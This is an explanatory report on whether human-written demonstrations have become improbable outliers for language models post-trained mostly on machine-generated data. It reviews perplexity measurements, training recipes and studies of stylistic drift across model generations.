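# Human demonstrations as low-likelihood outliers for models trained on machine-written text

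## What does it mean for human writing to be unlikely to a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes by drawing one fragment after another from those probabilities. The model can also compute the probability of text it didn't write, and it often gives human writing a lower probability than its own output. Developers used to teach models to answer questions by training them on answers written by people, but in the training recipes they publish today, most of the answers come from other models. This raises the concern that human examples may have become outliers, so improbable under current models that training on them works badly and automatic scoring ranks them too low. Each generation of models, trained on the output of the last, may be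 making the problem worse.

### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

The fragments are called tokens, and they may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), a vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A text's likelihood under a model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. This product is tiny for a text of several hundred tokens, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprise, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. If a text has a perplexity of 5, each token is on average as hard to predict as the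 roll of a fair five-sided die.

Perplexity is measured per token, which matters when comparing models with different vocabularies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one small model with a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and five larger models with vocabularies of about 250,000. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so two such models could assign a document the same likelihood and still have different perplexities.

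Every long text is improbable under a language model, including the model's own output, so "unlikely" needs a point of comparison. A low-likelihood outlier is a text whose likelihood is far below that of the texts the model tends to produce.

### How human demonstrations entered training

Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training adjusts it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The K2 team describes each document as a small dataset in which every token is a label for the context before it, and treats an occasional wrong token as a mislabelled example among many correct ones. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant, also called a post-trained model.

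In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential post-training recipe, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and had them write the answers that a good assistant would give. Such an answer, written by a person for a model to imitate, is called a human demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raised the model's probability for each token in these demonstrations, using the same objective as pre-training.

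Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, and OpenAI's customers wrote the other 1,430. People wrote less than these numbers suggest, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked cases. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens on contractors' prompts and 39 on customers' prompts. The average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report imply a total of about 620,000 tokens, including the demonstrations held out for validation, which is about as much text as a few novels.

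During fine-tuning, the validation loss, which is the average surprise of demonstrations kept out of training, was lowest after one pass over the data. The team made 16 passes anyway, because human ratings of the model's answers kept improving. So even when the method was new, people preferred the answers of a model that fit unseen human demonstrations less well, assigning them lower probability than an earlier version had.

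After SFT, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt with one labelled better. From these the team trained a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Training sets the scores so that the difference between two of them equals the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response:

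P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Reinforcement learning then shifted the assistant towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Each pair used to train the reward model contained two model outputs, so the pairs included no comparison between a person's answer and a machine's.

Model judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare texts, have since taken over much of the labelling from people. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Self-preference is narrower than a general preference for machine-written text, which a judge could have without favouring its own outputs over those of other models. Both preferences might come from familiarity, meaning how predictable a text is to the model that judges it or learns from it. Researchers usually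 measure familiarity by perplexity.

### How far machine-written text has replaced them

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (June 2024) states that over 98 per cent of the model's fine-tuning and preference data was machine-generated. People supplied only about 10,000 examples for SFT and another 10,000 for preferences. NVIDIA relied on machine-generated data because human data is slow and costly to collect and the existing public datasets were no longer good enough.

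Later training recipes often keep human-written prompts but replace the human answers. The fine-tuning set for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, has about 2.27 million examples. Some 6,800 of its prompts come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, and nearly 99,000 come from the multilingual collection Aya. The Olmo team discarded any existing answers to these prompts and used DeepSeek R1 to generate new ones with reasoning. The team also built its preference pairs without human judgments. For each prompt, it took one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion, and labelled the larger model's answer as better. A separate Olmo 3 mixture, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million examples, 7,132 of them from OpenAssistant. If volunteers wrote all the answers in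 those 7,132 examples, their answers make up about 0.34% of the mixture.

The reports from 2026 follow the same pattern. For the chat data of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took opening prompts from logs of real conversations, sampled several answers from the model GLM-5, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. GLM-5 also wrote the simulated user's later turns. The K2 team generated its fine-tuning data mainly with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and trained its largest model on 330 billion tokens of it, counting repeats. Developers also reuse each other's machine-written data. *Motif 3* (2026) takes most of its fine-tuning data from NVIDIA's published sets. *Rufus-Air* (2026) combines 17 public datasets, many of them with answers from DeepSeek, Qwen or GPT-OSS models, and commissioned no new human annotation.

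These mixtures still include human work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses real bug reports, sentence-by-sentence translations, and hardware designs from open-source repositories, and in some of the hardware tasks the original design is the target answer. But published recipes now rarely include full replies written by people for the model to copy. Outsiders cannot tell how rare such replies are in unpublished recipes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on text from language models, some of them unreleased, but does not give the share. Companies with larger budgets may well buy more human writing than open projects do.

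Pre-training has changed too, though less completely. The K2 team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, and four of its six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. "Base model" used to mean roughly a model of what people write, but it no longer does with so much machine-written text in the corpus.

### Two reasons for surprise

Suppose that *p* is the distribution of human writing, so that *p(x)* is the probability that a person writes text *x*, and that *q* is the distribution of a model. The average surprise of human text under the model is

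−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

The sum runs over all texts and weights each by how often people write it. Since ln q(x) equals ln p(x) minus ln [p(x)/q(x)], the expression splits in two:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The term −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is the entropy of human writing. It measures how much human writing varies, and no model's average surprise on that writing can be lower. The other term is the KL divergence from human writing to the model, which is the extra surprise from scoring human text with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model matches human writing exactly. Human text can therefore look unlikely because human writing varies or because the model's probabilities are wrong.

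For example, people might complete "The meeting will … at noon" with one of three words, while the model puts far too much probability on the most common one.

| Word | Probability among people | Probability under the model | Surprise under a perfect model (nats) | Surprise under this model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| begin | 0.3 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.53 |
| open | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 3.91 |
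| Average over human text | | | 1.03 | 1.59 |

Human text has a perplexity of about 4.9 under this model (the exponential of 1.59) and would have 2.8 under a perfect one. The difference between the averages, 0.56 nats, is the KL divergence. People write "start" half the time, and this model gives that word more probability than a perfect model would, so the whole excess comes from "begin" and "open".

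Now let the model write. It produces "start" nine times in ten, and its own text has an average surprise of only 0.38 nats, a perplexity of about 1.5. The gap between human text and the model's own is then 1.22 nats, and it too has two parts. About 0.65 is the difference in entropy, because people vary more than the model's output does, and about 0.56 is mismatch. (The parts miss the total by 0.01 through rounding.)

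A gap of this size matters little for one word, but it adds up over a paragraph. Over 100 independent choices of the same kind, the total surprise averages about 38 nats for the model's own text, with a standard deviation of about 8, and about 159 nats for human text. The human paragraph is then about fifteen standard deviations above the model's average, although every word in it is ordinary. Tokens in real text depend on one another, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but the gap still accumulates as the text gets longer.

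Either part of the gap can occur without the other. If a perfect model always chooses the most probable word, it writes "start" every time, and its text has a perplexity of 2, against 2.8 for human text. The model's probabilities are correct, so the whole gap comes from how it chooses words. This can happen in practice, since developers often sample with settings that favour probable tokens, as the Olmo team did in its evaluations. A model that swaps the first and last probabilities, giving "start" 0.2 and "open" 0.5, produces text that varies exactly as much as people's. Human text has a perplexity of 3.7 under this model, against 2.8 for the model's own text, and the whole gap comes from the mismatch between its probabilities and people's. A model that gives all three words a probability of one third is also wrong about people, but it shows no gap because every text has the same perplexity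 under it.

A perplexity score gives only the sum of the two parts, and with real text nobody can separate them because nobody knows the entropy of human writing. This seriously limits the evidence, since the parts call for different responses. Better training on human text can reduce mismatch. But variety among people is not a defect in the demonstrations, and a developer who removed it to make them more predictable would discard part of what a model could learn from them.

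The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. In the example, it is 0.56 nats from people to the model and 0.38 from the model to people. A model that wrote only "start" would have an infinite divergence in the first direction, because it gives no probability to words that people use half the time, but a divergence of 0.69 nats in the second. SFT on demonstrations uses the first direction and penalises a model for leaving out what the demonstrators do. The last phase of training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses the second, with specialised teacher models in place of people. The model being trained writes the text, and training penalises it for writing what the teachers would be unlikely to write. Text sampled from the model being trained is on-policy data, while text from any other source, including all human demonstrations, is off-policy.

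### The chain of claims

The worry about human demonstrations depends on five claims. The first is that human text is less likely under current models than their own text is. The second is that this gap grows from one generation of models to the next. The third is that low likelihood makes a demonstration harder to imitate, and the fourth is that it leads judges, reward models and other metrics to underrate human work. The fifth is that these effects compound, because training on machine-written text makes human text even less likely, which leaves even less of it in the next round of training data.

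None of these follows from the one before. A gap can exist without growing if larger models' fit to human writing improves at least as fast as post-training narrows their output. It can grow without hindering imitation, because SFT makes its largest corrections on tokens the model gave little probability. The model might therefore learn more from an unlikely demonstration than from a likely one, or the training might do damage elsewhere in the model. How human writing ranks depends on the scoring method. A score computed from likelihood is lower for unlikely text by construction, whereas a reward model of the InstructGPT kind has no likelihood term and could rank human answers high or low depending on what its labellers preferred.

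The later claims can also be true while the earlier ones are false. A judge that favours long answers would rank most of the 2022 demonstrations, at 18 or 39 tokens, near the bottom however probable they were. Compounding is related to model collapse, in which generative models repeatedly trained on model output lose rare content and later quality. It depends on more conditions than the other claims. Machine-written text must replace human text in the corpus rather than add to it, and the model must fail to distinguish the two. A sufficiently capable model could in principle learn both ways of writing and infer from the first few sentences which one a text uses.

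## How unlikely is human writing under current models?

How unlikely a text is depends on which model scores it. A researcher can have an outside model score both human and machine text, or have a model score human text alongside its own output. The second method is closer to what happens when a model learns from demonstrations.

### Early scores from GPT-2

For *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected human and ChatGPT answers to 24,322 English questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They scored the answers with a separate model, the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low perplexities, while the human answers had higher perplexities and a long tail of very high ones. The pattern held for single sentences, and for Chinese answers scored with a Chinese version of GPT-2.

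The human and ChatGPT answers differed in more than authorship. The human answers averaged 143 words and ChatGPT's 198, and people used a larger vocabulary and more slang. The answers were also scored by GPT-2, a small 2019 model that wrote none of them. ChatGPT's answers were more predictable under GPT-2 than the forum users' answers, but this comparison doesn't measure how likely the human answers were under ChatGPT itself.

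The difference can be much smaller when the content stays the same. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three recent models rewrite people's personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Rewrites probably keep some of the author's phrasing, so these figures may understate the gap for text that a model writes from scratch.

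Machine text can also be less predictable than human text. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) trained models to rewrite machine text in a human style. Under GPT-2, the human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.7, compared with 27.2 for rewrites by the small model BART-large and 9.0 for rewrites by the much larger Mistral-7B. BART-large's rewrites closely matched the human texts in word length and variety of vocabulary, while Mistral-7B's were wordy and repetitive. GPT-2's scores seem to reflect such features more than who wrote the text.

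### *Predicting vs. Acting*

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, ran an early systematic test of how post-training changes a model's predictions. They compared base models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and the original OLMo, with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. Each model scored nine collections of text. Three were typical pre-training material (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contained news and papers that appeared after the models were built, and four contained instructions or chat.

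The post-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine. This is unsurprising for web pages, since post-training pulls a model away from them, but more surprising for chat, which post-training prepares it for. However, people didn't write all of the chat. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, but a language model wrote the assistant's side in the two collections from Anthropic.

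Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The post-trained models improved but remained behind. The researchers conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover, so longer training might have closed the gap.

Post-training made the models worse at ranking candidate words, which overconfidence alone would not explain, because it would distort the probabilities but leave the order intact. The team had Llama 2 models predict the last word of narrative passages and counted how many wrong tokens ranked above the right one. After post-training, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the one with 70 billion. But the larger model's first guess was right almost as often as before (66.5 per cent of the time, against 67.6), so most of the decline was further down its list.

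When a post-trained model continued text it had written itself, its most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, however, the post-trained models spread their probability about as widely as the base models did, or slightly more widely.

Li and colleagues suggest that this narrowness is useful. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that the most common ten-token sequence appeared, on average, in 60 of a post-trained model's 100 answers. Such fixed phrases may work as an outline, making the rest of a long answer easier to plan. The team argues that a model of limited capacity must therefore give up some ability to predict arbitrary text to act coherently. The argument is informal, and the team's own data are some evidence against a strong version of it, because a model that is confident on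 its own text and uncertain on text written by people already distinguishes between the two to some degree.

### Newer models

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The human text was people's turns in Reddit threads, chatbot logs and conversations about tasks such as planning a trip. The paper measured each model's perplexity on the turn a person had written and on turns the model generated at the same point. The two were nearly the same for base models, but post-trained models had very low perplexity on their own turns and markedly higher perplexity on the human ones.

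A good model of people would show near parity, but the model in the previous section that gave every word the same probability also showed no gap. The prompts also differed, since base models saw only the conversation while post-trained models were told to play the user. Most of these turns are casual comments and requests, unlike the careful answers that developers use as demonstrations.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found a large gap even for base models. For each sentence in short stories from *The New Yorker* and writing workshops, a model received the preceding text and wrote a continuation with the same number of tokens. The same model then scored both the author's sentence and the continuation. Sui sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and did not exclude unlikely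 tokens. The table gives the median ratio of surprise per token in the author's sentence to that in the model's continuation, for some of the models on the *New Yorker* stories. The "thinking" versions are post-trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
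| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

Post-training widened the gap in most families, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small 24B. The effect was also smaller in larger models. Post-training raised the ratio by 38 per cent in OLMo 2 7B but by only 8 per cent in OLMo 2 32B. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so extrapolating to them in either direction would be risky.

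Sui also reports the ratio of perplexities, and the two ratios together roughly show where the widening comes from. For Olmo 3 7B, they imply that the base model's own text had about 1.1 nats of surprise per token and the author's text about 2.5. For the post-trained version, the figures are about 0.9 and 3.0, so the model's own writing became more predictable and the human writing became less likely by a larger amount.

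It is unclear why Sui's base models show a twofold gap while Kang and colleagues' show almost none. Genre may be part of the reason, since professional fiction may be harder to predict than conversation. It may not be the whole explanation, because Sui's post-trained models had ratios about as high for essays and news (3.1 and 3.3) as for creative writing (3.1). Part of the gap could also come from the software, which gave accurate probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Sui estimated the rest, and any error in those estimates would mainly affect the human text.

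Even if human text is less likely than machine text on average, individual human texts may not be outliers, because the two distributions could overlap heavily. Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*. They took film reviews, news articles, Wikipedia summaries and scientific abstracts, and had two models write new texts on the same subjects. Under a post-trained Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, human text had an average perplexity of 17.7 and the model's own text 4.2. A randomly chosen human text was less likely than a randomly chosen Llama text about 96 per cent of the time. Under GPT-2, the perplexities were 35.1 and 22.9, and the human text was less likely only 74 per cent of the time. For news, the GPT-2 figure was 45 per cent.

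Human texts tend to be outliers under the small post-trained Llama 3 model, and much less so under GPT-2. Yet they had lower perplexity under Llama 3 than under GPT-2 in every genre. Chang and colleagues warn against comparing perplexities across models, but the difference in tokens tends to raise Llama 3's perplexity, because its vocabulary is larger and each token covers more text. Llama 3 predicted human writing better than GPT-2 did, and the gap between human and machine writing was wider because it predicted its own writing better still.

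### Predicting what people choose

Researchers can also test how well a model predicts people's decisions instead of their prose. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games involving bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and simple choices such as whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The team gave each model the rules and the history of play, then rescaled its probabilities for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", to add up to one. The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. The team excluded pairs in which either model gave the decision words too little probability or both predicted poorly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

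The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also led in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, but fell behind from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that people rate fair and sensible answers highly, so post-training moves models towards how people ought to act. People often do act roughly as theory recommends in a single simple game, but over many rounds they bluff, retaliate and respond to their opponent's reputation. A general loss of ability could not easily explain why post-trained models do better on some tasks and worse on others.

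A model can succeed at predicting people's choices and fail at predicting their prose, though both test whether its probabilities match what people do. Suppose that a person accepts one offer and rejects another, and that a model gives acceptance a probability of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The accepted offer has the higher probability, so the model's probabilities correlate perfectly with the choices. Yet the model gave the rejection a probability of only 0.10, a surprise of 2.3 nats, which would greatly increase its perplexity. Rescaling also discards any probability the model gave to other words, and the test covers a single word, whereas a demonstration may contain hundreds. Li and colleagues found no collection of text on which post-training improved prediction, so the reversal in one-shot games may not occur in prose.

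### Likelihood and quality

A human demonstration's low likelihood under a model does not necessarily mean that the demonstration is bad or that the model is a bad assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most of them from community websites or written by the team. As training continued, the model's perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that had also supplied 400 of the training examples. The model's answers also improved over the same period, as graded by ChatGPT. Instead of relying on perplexity, the team chose when to end training by checking answers to 50 other prompts.

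A model judge may be biased, but InstructGPT showed the same pattern with human raters. This is probably because perplexity heavily penalises overconfidence, while the quality of an answer depends mostly on which tokens the model ranks near the top. The model in the previous section that wrote "start" nine times in ten was overconfident, but a reader would see nothing wrong with its sentences.

Likelihood is also a poor guide to the quality of individual texts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives several short passages with their perplexities under OLMo 2 13B. A repetitive passage and one with very simple vocabulary had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed passage with an unusual combination of words had the highest. In a larger comparison, Sui measured how the surprise of human sentences correlated with quality scores from a model trained on expert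 judgments of creative writing. The average correlation was positive but tiny, at 0.07, and close to zero for the *New Yorker* stories, so less likely sentences scored no worse on average.

People's preferences do not consistently follow likelihood either. Volunteers judged a sample of the answers that Guo and colleagues had collected, and found ChatGPT's answer more helpful than the human one for 57 per cent of the English questions. For medical questions the figure was 23 per cent, perhaps because ChatGPT gave long answers while the human experts were direct.

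### What a clean measurement would hold fixed

Length can also create or hide a gap, because the first tokens of a text have little context and are harder to predict. Suppose the first 20 tokens of any text have a surprise of 5 nats each and later ones 2. A text of 50 tokens then has a perplexity of about 25 and one of 200 tokens about 10, even if the same person wrote both. The human answers in the study by Guo and colleagues were shorter than the machine answers, which alone would make them look less likely.

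The effects of topic, genre and prompt wording are hard to separate. In Chang and colleagues' study, human film reviews had almost ten times the perplexity of Llama's own reviews, but human news articles had only about 1.6 times the perplexity of Llama's articles. The smaller gap for news could reflect how journalists write, but it could also come from the prompts. The news prompts contained a summary of the article, while the review prompts gave only the film's title and whether the review should be positive. A model that has to include specific facts writes less predictable text.

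A bare document may also put a post-trained model at a disadvantage, because developers train assistants on conversations with special markers between the turns. Shapira and colleagues checked this for decisions. The base models' lead fell from 9.7:1 to 5.0:1 when both models in a pair received plain text, and to 5.3:1 when both received the chat format. Format accounted for part of the lead, but most comparisons still favoured the base model.

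Sampling settings affect only the machine-written text in the comparison. Li and colleagues generated text by nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, and measured its effect on the output. When the base version of Llama 2 70B sampled from its full distribution, 94 per cent of its four-token sequences were unique. Restricting it to the top 70 per cent of the probability lowered this to 49 per cent, below the post-trained model's 53 per cent without any restriction. Because sampling settings can make the base model as repetitive as the post-trained one, the team also compared the two at similar levels of diversity, and the post-trained model was still more confident on its own text.

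A clean measurement would give people and models the same prompts and ask for the same kind of text at the same length. The human texts would be new, since a model may have memorised published ones. The models would sample at temperature 1 from their full distributions. A base model and its post-trained version would both score every text together with its prompt, once as plain text and once in the chat format. Researchers would divide the total surprise by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, to remove the effect of tokenisation. They would also collect many answers to each prompt, because they could not tell from a single human answer whether people vary more than the model or the model's probabilities are wrong.

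Each of these studies meets some of the conditions. Sui comes closest for fiction, and Kang and colleagues for conversation. Li and colleagues come closest for demonstrations, using the OpenAssistant data, but volunteers wrote those answers and the models that scored them are now several generations old. None of the studies scored text with a leading closed model. Outsiders could not run the full comparison on one because the developers do not release the base versions.

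## Is the gap between human and machine writing growing?

Perplexity studies are a poor guide to change over time, because they cover few generations of models and leave out the leading closed ones. Measures of style need only the text, so researchers can apply them to any model. A growing difference in style would suggest, but not prove, a growing gap in likelihood, because a model may write in one style and still predict another well. So far, machine writing has moved further from human writing on some measures, stayed about as far from it on others, and may have come slightly closer on a few.

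### How researchers measure style

The simplest measures concern vocabulary. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, can be computed by dividing the number of different words by the total. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so a long essay looks less varied than a short one by the same writer. To avoid this, researchers can count the different words in every stretch of 50 consecutive words and average the counts.

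Measuring grammatical variety requires a parser, a program that works out the structure of each sentence. Researchers count how often each construction occurs and often summarise the counts with the Shannon index, which is the entropy of the constructions' shares. A writer who uses two constructions equally often scores 0.69, and a writer who uses one of them nine times in ten scores 0.33. The index does not measure the distance between groups of writers, so two groups can have equal scores while favouring different constructions.

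A third approach goes back to the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 counted 67 features of English texts and grouped those that often occur together into six dimensions. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, both mark a text as narrative. How often the features occur depends heavily on register, the variety of language used in a situation such as conversation or news. According to the review of earlier work in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), machine text has more nouns formed from verbs and adjectives ("flexibility" from "flexible"), more present-participle clauses, and fewer modal verbs that express doubt than human text does.

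Finally, researchers can train a classifier to tell human from machine text and report how often it succeeds. Its success rate shows whether the two overlap, but is a poor measure of how far apart they are. If every machine text contained one telltale phrase, a classifier could be perfect even if the texts were otherwise identical to human ones. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite abstracts of scientific papers. A classifier trained on one version's rewrites, and set to mislabel 1 per cent of human abstracts as machine-written, typically caught 99.9 per cent of that version's rewrites. That rate could barely rise even if the gap were growing.

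### How far is far?

Two samples of human writing also differ from each other, so the distance between people and a model means little until someone compares it with the distance between people. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, built this comparison into their method. They took human texts in five registers (conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news), all from before the release of ChatGPT. Seven open models then wrote texts for the same situations. The team counted Biber's 67 features in every text and computed a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

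MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among machine texts − 2 × average similarity between human and machine texts

Similarity is 1 for two texts with identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. If human and machine texts are as similar to each other as texts within each group are, the terms cancel and the result is zero. The team also repeatedly drew pairs of separate human samples and computed the same quantity for them to find the range that chance alone produces. The models deviated from the human baseline in every set-up. The closest model varied by register, and larger models were not consistently closer than smaller ones.

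Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared each model with the author of a particular text. They gave the model the first 500 words of a human text, let it continue, and compared the result with what the author had written next. For each of Biber's dimensions, the score was

score = average difference between the author's continuation and the model's ÷ standard error of the difference between the author's own two parts

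The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared scores. By this measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B did very well in English. Its continuations differed from the authors' continuations about as much as the second parts of the authors' texts differed from the first parts.

Dividing by a standard error makes the score depend on the number of texts, because the standard error shrinks as that number grows. Suppose a model's texts are on average half a point less narrative than people's, and the differences between authors' two parts have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.5 and the model scores 1. With 2,500 texts, the standard error is 0.1 and the same model, writing in the same style, scores 5. Scores are therefore comparable within one collection of texts but not necessarily between collections. The best model in Czech scored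 close to 40, and the worst models in English scored barely higher. Models probably imitate Czech style less well, but the sizes of the two collections could account for some of the difference.

### Newer models against older ones

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) is the clearest report of a growing gap. In the study, 240 paid participants answered an essay question from an English proficiency test, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. Their education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and half were native speakers. Four versions of ChatGPT each answered the same question 30 times. The third column of the table shows each model's difference from the human average divided by 1.9 words, the typical standard deviation within a group of people.

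| Writer | Different words per 50 | Distance from people (standard deviations) | Words per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (range of eight group averages) | 38.3–38.7 | – | 266–287 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 1.5 | 468 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 | 1.6 | 543 |
| GPT-4.5 | 44.2 | 3.0 | 350 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 3.4 | 501 |

By this measure, the two models from 2025 were about twice as far from people as the two older ones. They also scored lower on an index of words that recur within 20 words of each other. People scored 16 to 17, the older models a little over 8, GPT-4.5 5.8, and o4-mini 4.8. But the trend did not hold for every measure. The models did not differ in how many synonyms they used, and GPT-4.5 came closest to people in length.

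The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The participants came from an online panel and received a flat fee, and Kendro and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have hurried. The models went from using about 41 different words per 50 to about 45. If careful human essayists averaged 45, the same change would mean that the models had become more like human writers. Education made no difference to the participants' scores, which is some evidence against this possibility, but all the participants wrote under the same conditions.

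*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in news writing. It compared opening paragraphs published in *The New York Times* in two periods, late 2023 to early 2024 and spring 2025, with paragraphs that models wrote for the same headlines. The older models were Llama, Falcon and Mistral models released before October 2023. The newer ones were Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a later Mistral. A parser based on a detailed formal grammar of English analysed every sentence.

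| Texts | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Older models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Newer models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

The gap in average sentence length hardly grew. The older models' sentences were about 4 tokens shorter than journalists', and most of the newer models' were about 4 tokens longer (Llama 3.3's were nearly 8 tokens longer). The larger change, which the averages don't show, was in the use of short sentences. The older models used them slightly more often than journalists did, whereas the newer ones almost never wrote them.

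The newer models' writing was also less varied than the older models'. Journalists used the widest range of grammatical constructions, the older models a narrower one and the newer models the narrowest. The older models used a wider range of lexical types (fine-grained grammatical classes such as "transitive verb with a noun phrase as its object") than the journalists, while the newer models used a narrower one. This is compatible with the rising lexical diversity that Kendro and colleagues found, because a model can avoid repeating words within an essay and still use the same few kinds of word in every text.

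The comparison is seriously confounded because all of the older models were base models, which continued the headline and first words of the article, while all of the newer ones were post-trained assistants. The newer models also received instructions to write one paragraph of several sentences. Size does not explain the change, because the share of short sentences fell from 38 to 4 per cent between two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters each. Post-training might well explain it, and if so, a base model released in 2025 could have written much like the older ones.

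The benchmark by Milička and colleagues suggests the same. The two base models it covers in English, OpenAI's old davinci-002 and the newer Llama 3.1, were among the best at matching people's style. Newer and larger assistants were not consistently better. Most assistants made texts less involved and conversational, with more explicit references that a reader can follow without knowing the situation.

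In the same study, the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt used in the ChatGPT app (the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message) instead of a one-line request to continue the text. Its style was then closer to that of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style under the short prompt. Studies that compare successive versions of a chatbot may therefore pick up changes in its instructions as well as in the model.

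### Which way are models moving?

OpenAI's newer models seem to have different habits from GPT-4, so their distance from human writing could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. If the newer models had exaggerated GPT-4's habits, a classifier trained on GPT-4 should detect their rewrites easily. But Nakajima and Mizuno's GPT-4 classifier detected at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. Their classifiers trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 detected at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites.

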